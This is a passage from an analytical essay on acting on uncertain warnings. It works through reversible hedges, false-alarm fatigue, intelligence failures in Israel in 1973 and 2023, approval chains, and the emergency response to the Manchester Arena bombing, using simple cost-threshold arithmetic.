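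The action threshold for a reversible step can be much lower than the threshold for full commitment. Suppose the duty officer can move the ten crews to a crossroads between East and West while a patrol checks the report. The move loses 2 units in fuel and effort, and the crews can still reach West in time. If the patrol finds a fire in East, the crews get there sooner and save 20 units more than if they had waited at the station. Moving them is worthwhile if the chance of a real threat is above 2/20, or 10%. The officer should therefore move the crews if the report has a 15.5% chance of being real, even though that chance is too low to justify fully committing them.

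At 15.5%, there are five to six false alarms for every real threat. The officer will move the crews about 6.5 times for each fire, losing 13 units in total to save 20. If each move lost 4 units, the total would be 26 and the crews should stay where they are. A reversible step is mostly taken in response to false alarms, so it has to do little enough harm to be repeated. SAC might see hundreds of false warnings and never a real attack, so each launch had to do very little harm.

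Launching bombers on a false alarm carried risks, although White thought it would not involve "the slightest risk". Aircraft that have just flown for hours need fuel and maintenance before they can respond to the next warning. They could also have accidents. SAC later kept some nuclear bombers in the air as a routine precaution, and two of them crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

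The other side might also react to the launch. A step that is physically easy to undo may be much harder to reverse once an opponent has responded to it. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders. The crews knew they would turn back unless ordered to continue, but a Soviet radar operator could see only that they were coming. If the Soviet Union had launched its own bombers in response, American radar would have detected them and the original warning would have seemed to be confirmed.

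Fail-safe solved the problem of doubtful warnings by making launch recallable, but it still needed enough warning for the bombers to take off. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, had already pointed out that intercontinental missiles could arrive with almost no warning, which would make the defences planned for the 1950s useless. Albert Wohlstetter's RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* criticised other writers for assuming that an attack would come by a route that gave plenty of notice.

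### Making vaccine and injecting it

Officials can store vaccine doses and decide later whether to use them, but they cannot reverse an injection. In 1976 the US government decided to stockpile swine flu vaccine and to inject it, both at the same time. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study written for the next administration's health secretary, reconstructs how this happened.

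In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits, including the one who died. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no specific antibodies to it. Further tests brought the number of cases to thirteen and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Yet investigators found no human spread outside the camp, and new flu cases at Fort Dix came from the common Victoria strain.

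CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare figures. Few expected a severe one. The manufacturers needed an answer quickly because they grew vaccine in hens' eggs and would have to arrange new supplies of eggs. The committee agreed that the manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to administer it.

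Russell Alexander, a public health specialist at the University of Washington, asked what would make the government switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the doses, but nobody answered him. David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that combined manufacture, planning and mass vaccination in one "go or no go" decision. Only the order for vaccine had to meet the deadline, which was two weeks away. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American.

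Alexander wrote to Sencer after the announcement. He agreed that the government should make the vaccine and plan for its use, but thought it should not start injecting people unless swine flu appeared again. He objected in general to putting foreign material into 200 million bodies without a clear need. The British government chose a programme for high-risk groups and a small stockpile, which was closer to his advice.

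CDC opposed stockpiling mainly because vaccinating people after a pandemic began would take too long. Immunity took two weeks to develop after an injection. CDC staff thought mass vaccination would take two to three months once it started, while a pandemic strain would be widespread in less than two months. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, had supported the programme in March but argued for an active stockpile in June. He wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate everyone in an area within a day or two of an order from CDC.

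The disagreement depended on how fast people could give the injections. One state health commissioner claimed that he could have vaccinated his whole state in six weeks. Immunity would have taken two more weeks, and if cases doubled every week, they could have grown 256-fold by then. Under Sabin's plan they would have grown little more than fourfold, but nobody had shown that his volunteers could vaccinate people that quickly.

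The programme's record gives some support to CDC. In the second week of November, the best week for which Neustadt and Fineberg give a figure, the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, vaccinating 150 million would have taken more than five months. Neustadt and Fineberg think a visible outbreak would have made everyone work much faster. This is plausible, but the evidence is largely what sceptical officials told them afterwards.

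Vaccination began on 1 October. By then the southern hemisphere had been through its flu season without any sign of the virus, and trials had shown that single doses worked poorly in children. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people.

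The first estimates put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the normal rate, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. At those rates, roughly 380 of 40 million people would develop the syndrome and roughly 20 would die. The expected pandemic never came. Only one person, in Missouri, caught swine flu that autumn without a direct link to pigs.

Stockpiling was not obviously the right choice given the numbers available in March. Suppose waiting for a second outbreak would have led to 10,000 extra deaths in a pandemic. On the later estimate of the risk, vaccinating 150 million people would have caused about 75 deaths. Counting only deaths, vaccinating first was better if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.75%, and most of the advisers thought it was at least 2%. But officials in March did not know how dangerous the vaccine was, and this calculation leaves out paralysis,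 work taken from other health programmes and damage to public trust.

The stronger criticism is that the government had no plan to repeat the calculation in October. Six months without spread should have lowered the estimated chance of a pandemic considerably, perhaps below the threshold. Sencer told Neustadt and Fineberg that officials had reconsidered the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg replied that nobody had stated the plan's assumptions in March, so reviewers had little to check new evidence against.

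### What makes a hedge useful

A hedge has to be large enough to affect the outcome even if the rest of the reserve never arrives, or at least to hold until it does. Two crews may keep a small fire from spreading for half an hour, but that helps only if the other eight can get there within that time. A weak hedge can do harm by making the people in charge feel they have dealt with the warning. The small team that Israel sent south before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 shows how little such a precaution may achieve when the threat is much larger than expected.

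The Fort Dix case also shows why it matters how quickly an organisation can extend a hedge. A vaccine stockpile is useful only if people are ready to administer it. Sabin proposed training them beforehand. Storing the doses without that training would have left the slowest part of the work until after the next outbreak.

A reversible step can still be expensive. CDC estimated the total cost of its swine flu programme at $134 million, of which $100 million was for vaccine, so stockpiling the vaccine instead of giving it would have saved at most about a quarter of the money. Making the vaccine also took up capacity that manufacturers would otherwise have used for ordinary flu vaccine. They stopped producing vaccine against the Victoria strain and mixed what they already had with swine flu vaccine, to protect high-risk people against both.

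Combining the swine flu and Victoria flu vaccines made the programme harder to reverse. When the government suspended swine flu vaccination in December, it also withdrew the only available protection against Victoria flu. The following month that strain broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the combined vaccine despite the risk of paralysis. He released it for high-risk groups. If manufacturers had kept some Victoria vaccine separate, he could have protected these groups against Victoria flu without accepting that risk.

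Even a well-designed hedge can become hard to stop, because people make plans and promises around the first step, and stopping then looks like failure. At a meeting in June 1976, state officials said their preparations had gone too far for them to switch to Sabin's scheme. Having the means to act can also make inaction harder to defend, even when the evidence has weakened. Before that meeting, one of Sencer's colleagues had warned him how a stockpile might look if people died in a pandemic: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

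There is a reasonable case for deciding everything at once. Paul O'Neill, then deputy head of the White House budget office, told Neustadt and Fineberg that he saw no reason to give a busy president a second decision, which might also make the president look indecisive. A second decision does take time, and opponents of the policy can use it to obstruct action that has become urgent. Sencer may have had reason to fear such obstruction from a budget office that distrusted him.

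Neustadt and Fineberg suggest solving both problems by settling the second decision in advance. Sencer could have asked for a rule that would start mass vaccination automatically after another outbreak of a stated size. He would not have had to win the argument again during an emergency, and without such an outbreak nobody would have had to explain why the doses were still in storage. The rule should also set a date for standing down or reviewing the plan, because otherwise a hedge can continue while everyone waits for evidence that never comes. A waiting period at an AI company likewise needs a stated result that would end it and another that would extend it.

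Such a rule is easier to use against a disease than against an opponent. Health officials can publish the size of outbreak that would start vaccination, since a virus will not change its behaviour in response. An attacker who knows what will release a reserve can fake that trigger to draw the reserve to the wrong place, or stay just below it while preparing the real attack. A commander can reduce this danger by keeping the trigger secret and basing it on something hard to fake.

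## How earlier false alarms affect the next decision

An opponent who can trigger a defender's alarm can do so repeatedly until the defender stops responding. Faulty equipment can have the same effect.

Each false alarm is a reason to trust the next alarm less. Suppose the duty officer has little experience of alarms from East, and his belief about them is equivalent to a record of five alarms, one of which was true. He gives the next alarm a 20% chance of being real, which is exactly the threshold for sending the crews while West needs cover. One more false alarm would change his decision, because it would lower the chance to one in six, or about 17%. After five more, the chance would be 10%.

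How fast a person's trust in an alarm should fall depends on how much they already knew about its record. If 20 of the previous 100 alarms had been real, five more false ones would lower the estimated chance that the next is real only from 20% to 19%. When one alarm in five is real, five in a row will all be false about a third of the time. People who give up on a long-established alarm after a bad month usually give that month too much weight.

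### When the record misleads

This way of learning is sound if the next alarm comes from the same source and under the same conditions as the earlier ones, but an opponent may have arranged for either to be different.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is staging the alarms and will stage exactly five harmless ones before attacking on the sixth. He gives the first alarm an 18% chance of being real. After five false alarms, he should give the sixth a 28% chance, which justifies sending the crews even though the same false alarms reassured him before. The chance rises because the staged plan was certain to produce five false alarms, while ordinary alarms, given his limited earlier record, had only a 44% chance of doing so.

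But in practice an officer would not know the number. If the attack is equally likely to come on any of the first ten alarms, the chance after five false ones is about 11%, hardly more than the 10% that an officer who suspects nothing would estimate. Suspicion alone therefore helps little. The officer needs some sign that would appear in an attack but not in a rehearsal.

The record of past alarms can also mislead when the response prevents the harm. Suppose crews answer 100 alarms, of which 20 are real, and in 15 of those cases the arsonist sees the crews arrive and gives up. The record then shows only five fires. If an officer concludes that 5% of alarms are real and stops sending crews, fires will follow 20% of alarms. The absence of a fire is stronger evidence that an alarm was false when no crew was sent than when one was.

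### Do people stop responding?

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm takes six villagers away from work for an hour each, and a wolf puts three sheep at risk. Responding is therefore worthwhile even when the probability of a wolf is modest, so a boy who serves the village well will raise many false alarms.

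The villagers may lose patience after false alarms. Suppose each one makes people a tenth less likely to respond to the next real threat. In the control room, responding to a real threat gains 64 units, so each false alarm would add an expected loss of 6.4 units, and the threshold for acting would rise from 20% to about 26%. Finding out whether people do lose patience, and how quickly, requires experiments.

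The standard work on the effect is *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the threat. He began with simple threats and later added tasks and ways for the volunteers to protect themselves. According to the American science magazine Nautilus, every false alarm made the warnings less credible. However, his volunteers learned immediately and with certainty that each alarm had been false, which people who receive a public warning often do not.

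Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a later experiment in which participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. One version of the advice recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those recommendations were false alarms. Another recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms. Participants who received the second version trusted the warnings less and followed the advice less often. The effect was moderate, but the share of false alarms was only slightly higher in the second version (68% versus 64%).

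Missed dangers affect trust too. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Participants whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than those with accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed dangerous seasons bought more, whether or not they had received a warning, because they no longer believed forecasts that said they were safe.

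The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from tornadoes in the United States, where about three quarters of official warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that proved false). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. False alarms mattered about as much as how early the warning came. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives by issuing more or fewer warnings.

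Their data show who died, but not who ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornado events or warnings and asked how they had responded. For each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that a person had taken any protective action fell by about 2%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by nearly 5%.

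That result has weaknesses. Only 11% of the people sampled responded, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% in their counties. Each county's ratio also included the year of the event itself, so a warning with no tornado both raised the ratio and gave people less reason to shelter. This could produce part of the correlation without any loss of trust.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44% said it would make them more critical. The most common emotional changes after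 a false alarm were relief and gratitude.

This survey is larger, but it was less likely to detect an effect. The false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, and almost a third of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, so there were few places with accurate warnings for comparison. The survey also relied on people's memory of a tornado that, for some, may have happened years earlier.

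In both surveys, people did not know how often their warnings were wrong. Nearly two thirds of Trainor and colleagues' interviewees rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average. If false alarms do reduce sheltering, they must do so without people keeping count, perhaps through habit or through watching what the neighbours do, but neither study tested this.

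False alarms can have opposite effects even in one town. In Carnation, Washington, the alarm for an upstream dam went off by mistake eight times in about four years. The first time, traffic jammed the roads out of town. Nautilus reports that the mayor has driven to the evacuation site at each alarm since and found that nobody follows him. But the director of the senior centre says the alarms have left its staff better prepared. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) accepts that frequent false alarms weaken the response over time, and advises agencies to be open about them to keep people's trust.

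The evidence supports a modest cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms make people less likely to act on the next warning, but the size of the effect is uncertain. This evidence comes from members of the public, who lose perhaps half an hour by sheltering. A government loses far more when it mobilises an army, and its decision-makers keep a record of that loss.

### Israel in 1973

Most Israeli soldiers in 1973 were reservists, who needed two or three days to reach the front in full strength. Israel therefore depended on warning, but calling up the reserves disrupted the whole economy.

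In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war in May. Eli Zeira, the head of Israel's military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was less sure, and with the support of the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, he put the army on the Blue-White alert from April until August. The army moved equipment forward, sped up the formation of new units and called up some reservists. Egypt did not attack during the alert, which cost between about $10 million and $35 million according to published estimates.

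The alert changed which officers people believed, as well as which warning signs. Zeira had said war was unlikely and had been right, while Elazar seemed to have wasted the money spent on the alert. When the two men disagreed again in the autumn, Zeira's opinion carried more weight.

Whether the spring alarm was false is still disputed. In his memoirs Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, wrote that he had never intended to attack in May and had staged the preparations to deceive Israel. According to other accounts, he planned a real attack but postponed it because Syria was not ready and Soviet weapons had yet to arrive. The Israeli alert may instead have deterred him. Sadat had an obvious interest in appearing to have planned everything, so his version deserves some suspicion. The evidence that he was waiting for Syria and the Soviet weapons seems stronger than the evidence that Israel deterred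 him, since Egyptian accounts contain much more about those two problems than about anything Israel did.

Israeli intelligence treated the spring alert as a false alarm, but there were two other possible explanations. Sadat might have postponed the attack, in which case the signs were accurate except for the date, and Israel should have become more worried as the summer went on. Or the alert might have deterred him, in which case the money was well spent. Of the three explanations, only the first made the next set of signs easier to dismiss.

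Egypt also made those signs routine. According to Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, the army called up and released reservists 22 times before the war. On 1 October it began a large exercise near the Suez Canal, as it had in earlier autumns, and on 4 October it publicly released some of the men it had just called up.

Egypt could repeat its call-ups far more easily than Israel could answer them. Suppose that mobilising in time would have reduced Israel's losses by $700 million, a small part of the several billion dollars the war cost. At $35 million per mobilisation, responding is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%. But responding to all 22 Egyptian call-ups would have cost $770 million, more than it could have saved. Israel was right to ignore most of them, but it needed some way to recognise the one that preceded the attack.

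Analysts in Zeira's department worked from a mistaken assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". Wagner (2024), in *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, summarises it as the belief that Egypt would go to war only to regain all the territory it had lost in 1967, and that it would not attack because it lacked the means to do that. This let the analysts explain the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. They attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of Israel, whose air force had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September.

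On the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which it had no reason to do for an exercise. The next day, Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan Heights, facing Syria. He did not call up the reserves, because military intelligence still rated war unlikely and he expected to get a clearer warning.

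Israel could also have checked using the "special means", secret listening equipment that military intelligence had in Egypt, but Zeira did not activate it for fear that the Egyptians would discover it. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) recounts that the head of the signals intelligence unit had pressed Zeira to activate it, without success. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, responded to Zeira's fear of discovery by saying that "the existence of the sources is not an end in itself".

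The clear warning came before dawn on 6 October. Ashraf Marwan, a secret agent for Israel and a son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria would attack towards evening that day. He had also warned of an attack that spring.

Elazar wanted to mobilise 100,000 to 120,000 men at once and to bomb Syria first. Dayan thought about 70,000 would be enough for defence. He was reluctant to mobilise the whole army on one source's word, and he feared that a larger call-up would make Israel look like the aggressor. They took the question to the prime minister, Golda Meir, who approved Elazar's larger figure soon after nine o'clock but refused the air strike because she expected to need American help. The attack began around two in the afternoon.

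The argument had taken about three hours, which may have mattered on the Golan, where reservists were fighting by the next morning. But a call-up on 5 October, when the Soviet families were leaving, would have gained a full day. By the figures above, a 5% chance of war was enough to justify that call-up, and nobody had asked Zeira whether by "low" he meant more or less than 5%.

### The night before 7 October 2023

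Fifty years later, Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, sent thousands of attackers into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. What the public knows about the night before comes mainly from leaks and from internal inquiries by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the domestic security service, the Shin Bet. Wagner warned early on that the leaks were probably genuine but that someone had chosen them to keep attention on the military's failures.

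One of the signs came from Israeli SIM cards that, by Ilnai's account, the Shin Bet had placed in Gaza over several years to learn when Hamas's elite troops were preparing to move. Forty-five came on between the evening of 5 October and about two hours before the attack. According to Shin Bet findings listed in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), agents dismissed the sign because a similar number had come on at the same time of year in 2022 and nothing had followed.

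A single harmless activation is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Even if one in five led to an attack, the first would have an 80% chance of passing without one. An officer with a thin record who put the risk at 20% should lower it only to 17% after one harmless activation. The Jerusalem Post reports that intelligence officials told commanders such activations had happened many times before, which would be better evidence if the earlier ones resembled this one.

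IDF investigators counted five warning signs in all, including unusual movements among Hamas's rocket units. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers found a plausible explanation for each. Usually it was that something similar had happened before. They also thought Hamas might be on alert because it feared Israel was about to assassinate its leaders, after reports of a cabinet meeting had leaked. The border had been unusually quiet that Friday, after a summer of weekly riots, and this reassured people. (A later account of the army's findings, from Channel 12, has the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, presenting three signs to senior officers instead of five.)

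Explaining away each sign separately ignores their combined weight. Suppose the chance of an invasion on any given night was one in 1,000, and each sign was twice as likely before an invasion as otherwise. If the five signs were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 3%. But a Hamas exercise or a scare about assassinations could have produced all five at once. They would then count for little more than one sign, and the chance would be about 0.2%. The officers therefore had some reason to think an invasion unlikely, even considering all the signs together.

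Israel also had reasons to start from a higher figure. It had obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and 2022, and soldiers who watched the border had been reporting drills for months. Hamas made little effort to hide the drills, and, as with the Egyptian exercises, each one that led to nothing made the next look more ordinary.

At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet told other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating phones, which, with other signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity". Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, discussed the signs with Finkelman by telephone, but they did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. Hamas killed 157 of those soldiers in the attack that followed.

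### Protecting the source

The commanders held back because they feared that visible troop movements might reveal to Hamas that Israel was tracking its phones. Hamas might also mistake the movements for the start of an Israeli attack and strike first, a danger that the Shin Bet in particular stressed. At about half past three, Shlomi Binder, then head of the army's Operations Division, told a senior air force officer about the signs and asked him to do nothing conspicuous. Ilnai reports that the officer went back to sleep until the sirens woke him.

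These worries were reasonable. Israel had lost sources in Gaza before, and in an earlier round of fighting it had bombed only the two tunnels that had Hamas fighters inside, which could have shown Hamas that someone was telling Israel where its fighters were. But the Shin Bet had taken great risks with the SIM cards to get warning of this kind of attack, and the cards were no use for this if commanders would not act on them for fear of losing them. The Agranat Commission had made the same criticism of Zeira.

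Protecting sources was also a reason to avoid visible steps, but not discreet ones. Hamas would have seen very little if soldiers had been told to sleep in their boots or woken before dawn inside their bases. The IDF investigators concluded that commanders could have improved readiness without exposing the sources, and that the commanders' thinking had been rigid but they had not been negligent. According to a redone inquiry, reported by Israel National News citing Channel 12, the main instruction that night was to raise readiness without raising the army's profile. That was a reasonable aim, but the commanders took no significant step towards it.

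Ilnai adds, in an account published in June 2026, that Halevi did order some quiet measures. The account draws on unnamed officers and on inquiry material that the army has not released. Halevi wanted troops at Zikim beach by daybreak and at the mouth of a tunnel further south, and he told Finkelman to "receive the morning forcefully". No force went to the tunnel. Finkelman found that a squad already covered the beach each morning and sent no other troops there, though the division's commander did obtain a small boat. The same commander told his brigades to keep away from the fence in the morning in case of a bomb or an anti-tank missile, which was a sensible precaution against those threats but not against the attack that came.

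The Shin Bet sent a team of about a dozen to the south, and many of them died. The team was too small to affect an attack of this size unless others followed quickly, and nobody had arranged for that.

Several points remain in dispute. A former senior officer told Ilnai that Halevi used source protection mainly to keep every decision in his own hands, while others who know him describe a sincere and long-standing fear of losing sources. Halevi's main call began at half past three according to Ilnai, and at four according to The Jerusalem Post. It is also unclear how much an alert would have achieved. The investigators thought it might at least have disrupted the invasion. An alert probably would not have enabled 671 soldiers to stop thousands of attackers, but soldiers already awake and in position could have held some posts for longer.

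Not long before 7 October, Halevi's staff had let him sleep through a vague report that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, meant to kill a former defence minister. A bomb went off on the man's cycling route the next morning, and Halevi was angry that nobody had woken him. According to Ilnai, this earlier miss is why his staff telephoned him with a doubtful warning on 7 October. But they also assured him that all the intelligence officers agreed nothing unusual was likely.

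### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, gave the best-known defence of people who miss such signs. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the Japanese attack of December 1941, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around it. A signal is clear after the event because everyone then knows which disaster it pointed to, but beforehand it is one of many signs, most of which point elsewhere.

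In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the locations of ships in Pearl Harbor by area. American codebreakers read the message weeks before the attack. Japan was also collecting information about ships in many other ports, although in hindsight the message looks like a plan for bombing the fleet. Wohlstetter also described three earlier alerts in Hawaii, one in 1940 and two in 1941, that passed without an attack.

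Her argument is strong against anyone who simply lists the five signs of October 2023 and asks how the officers could have missed them, because such a list leaves out the nights when similar signs meant nothing. Richard Betts, a political scientist, went further and argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, so governments should prepare to be surprised.

Hanauer and Connell (2024) argue in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that junior Israeli analysts and border sentries had already picked out the signals, but their superiors rejected their conclusions, so noise does not explain the failure. Shortly before the attack, V., a signals intelligence sergeant, wrote to senior officers that Hamas had practised its invasion plan and could carry it out when ordered. A lieutenant colonel replied to one of her warnings, "It sounds imaginary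 to me."

V. is well known because she was right, so hindsight plays a part in this argument too. To judge whether her superiors should have believed her, we would need to know how many equally confident warnings of other attacks they had received that proved wrong, and no published inquiry gives that number. Her warnings were still much more than noise, because she compared what Hamas was practising with a written plan Israel already held. The lieutenant colonel could have asked what Hamas would be doing differently if the plan were real.

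Wagner suggests judging intelligence officers by their methods and not by the result. The test is whether they considered other explanations, recorded why they rejected a warning, and said what would change their minds. It can be applied without hindsight, and the Israeli officers do badly on it. The IDF investigators found that nobody made a structured assessment that night, and that officers relied on old assumptions to dismiss each sign.

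Wohlstetter's point excuses a mistaken estimate better than it excuses a decision. It excuses much of what Israeli intelligence believed in 1973 until the Soviet families left. It is a weaker excuse for the decision not to call up the reserves on 5 October, because even a small chance of war would have justified a call-up. An even smaller chance of attack would have justified the quiet precautions on the night of 6 October 2023.

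Halevi had written "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a sheet of paper and listed below it the dangers he could imagine, a landing at the beach and a raid through the tunnel. He did not imagine a mass invasion, and many careful officers would not have either on that evening's evidence. But soldiers who were awake and armed would have been safer against the raids he did imagine, so he had enough reason to wake them even without foreseeing the invasion.

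## Who may release the reserve, and on what information

An officer who thinks a warning justifies action may still need someone else's permission. In June 1944 two German armoured divisions waited about ten hours because only Hitler could release them. The number of people who must agree affects how much evidence an organisation needs before it acts, even if they all judge warnings the same way.

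*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one of several people can approve it, even if another has rejected it. The paper is about economic projects, but the comparison applies just as well to warnings.

Suppose two officers separately investigate each report of danger. Each approves a response to 80% of real threats and 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, the service responds to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of real threats and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false ones. If either may act alone, it responds to 96% of real threats and 36% of false ones.

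The two rules lead to different actions only when the officers disagree. A yes vote multiplies the odds of a real threat by four and a no vote divides them by four, so a split vote leaves the probability unchanged, at 15.5% for the report from East. Two yes votes raise it to about 75%. A service that lets either officer act will therefore send the crews at 15.5%, and one that requires both will not, whatever the officers think the action threshold should be.

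When West needs cover, the right threshold is 20%, so the service should require both officers to agree. Requiring agreement gains an average of 5.8 units per report, compared with 4.7 if either officer may act alone. If other crews cover West, the threshold is 10% and letting either officer act is better, with an average gain of 8.3 units compared with 6.9 if both must agree.

Longer chains of approval make an organisation much more cautious. If five such officers must approve a warning, only 33% of real threats lead to a response. The officers can compensate by approving on weaker evidence, but then each may rely on the others to check it.

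All this assumes the officers make their mistakes independently. If they read the same briefing, they will often be wrong together. The table includes a case where the second officer copies the first officer half of the time.

| Rule | Response to real threats | Response to false ones |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 80% | 20% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 4% |
| Either may act | 96% | 36% |
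| Both must agree, with copying | 72% | 12% |
| Either may act, with copying | 88% | 28% |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 10% |

If the second officer always copied the first, both rules would give 80% and 20%, and the second approval would only add delay. A majority of three independent officers makes fewer errors of both kinds than one officer, but it takes more work. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, studied this trade-off and how large a majority a committee should require.

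A right to refuse has the same effect as a requirement to approve. If a rescue needs the police, the ambulance service and the fire service, and each can keep its own staff away, the three form a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense even though none commands the others.

### Manchester, 22 May 2017

A suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer at the Manchester Arena, at the end of a concert. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a public inquiry chaired by Sir John Saunders, reconstructed the emergency response.

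| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:31 | Greater Manchester Police receive the first emergency call |
| 22:34 | The police duty officer and the fire control room learn of the attack |
| 22:40 | The fire service's liaison officer orders crews to gather at Philips Park fire station |
| 22:43 | Armed police make a quick check of the City Room |
| 22:47 | The duty officer declares Operation Plato |
| 22:53 | The first ambulance service paramedic enters the City Room |
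| 23:15 | Two more paramedics enter |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room |
| 00:15 | Police tell the fire service about Operation Plato |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine reaches the arena complex |

Operation Plato is the national plan for responding to an attack by armed terrorists who move about looking for victims. Inspector Dale Sexton, the duty officer, declared it after mistaken reports of gunfire. The Independent reported that Saunders thought the declaration was correct given what Sexton knew, but found that Sexton's failure to share the declaration had "significant consequences".

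Under the plan, police should divide the scene into a hot zone, where attackers may be present, a warm zone, where they might return, and a cold zone, with no known threat. Ordinary rescuers work in the cold zone, and specially trained crews can also enter the warm one. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists the failures to consider zones and to keep the declaration under review among the inquiry's main criticisms.

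The services also gathered in different places. Fire crews left Manchester Central fire station for Philips Park, which was further from the arena, while ambulances gathered at Manchester Central. The British Transport Police chose a car park. At 00:15, while a police commander was telling one fire officer about Plato, another fire officer asked his own control room whether police had declared it and was told they had not.

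There was a good reason to keep crews away at first. A second bomb or a gunman could have killed the rescuers, leaving more people injured and fewer to help them. Saunders found that some commanders were too cautious about the safety of the people they would have to send, but that the commanders were not afraid for themselves.

The fire service ordered crews to gather at Philips Park seven minutes before the Plato declaration, so Sexton's silence did not cause the original decision to hold back. Hearing the word "Plato" alone might not have brought the crews forward either. Without zones, they would have taken it to mean that a gunman might be anywhere, so they needed to know what the police had found.

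Suppose there was a 30% chance of a gunman in the City Room, and a search by armed police would miss him 10% of the time. If they searched and found nobody, the chance would fall to about 4%. If the crews should enter only when the chance is below 10%, a commander who knew about the search would send them in and one who did not would keep them away, even though both used the same threshold.

The police commander in the City Room, the firearms officers, and the only paramedic there in the first 44 minutes all thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. Nobody asked the commander or the firearms officers what they thought. The original order was reasonable for perhaps 15 minutes, but after that the fire service was holding back because it lacked information that the police already had.

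Only three ambulance service paramedics went into the City Room. Police, arena staff and members of the public carried injured people out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. The fire crews had proper stretchers, but they arrived almost an hour after the last living casualty had left the room.

Saunders concluded that one victim, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better. He found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have survived, and no possibility for the other 20. Atkinson left the City Room 46 minutes after the first emergency call and reached hospital 49 minutes after that. Firefighters could have helped to get him out sooner, but their absence cannot explain the whole delay, because about half of it came after he had left the room.

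### Changes since the attack

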